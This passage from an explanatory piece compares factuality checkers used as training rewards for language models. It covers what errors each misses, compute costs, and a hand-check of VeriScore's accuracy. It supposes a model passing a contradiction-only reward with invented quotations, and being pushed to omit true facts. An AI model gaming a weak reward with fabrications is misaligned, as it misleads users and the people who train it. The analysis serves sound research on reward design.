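| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Looks for contradictions in saved web pages | Inventions that nothing contradicts |
| FORK | Asks a language model about each sentence | Falsehoods the model believes |
| Li and colleagues | Uses a small model trained on verified claims | False claims that resemble true ones |
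| Jhaveri and colleagues | Compares each claim with the conversation | Errors in reading the conversation |

A reward that penalises only contradictions would allow the mayor's invented remarks, because no page records what the mayor did or didn't say. A checker that requires support would reject them. FORK's checker has no access to a newspaper article, so it would have to rely on whether the quotation sounds plausible. FORK could still penalise the remarks as unnecessary, unless the rubric required them.

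Better checking also takes more time or hardware. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reduced the time to check an answer from two minutes to under five seconds, but used 32 high-end graphics processors to do it. Li and colleagues report that their reward takes 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for one that searches for evidence each time. Their checklists and truthfulness model take about 20 hours to prepare, but developers can reuse them.

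Another problem with requiring evidence is that a checker may fail to find it. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. On the claims where they agreed, VeriScore, the kind of checker used by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on it would seldom credit a false claim, but it would often penalise a true one. That could teach a model to leave out facts that aren't well documented, even when it could state them correctly.
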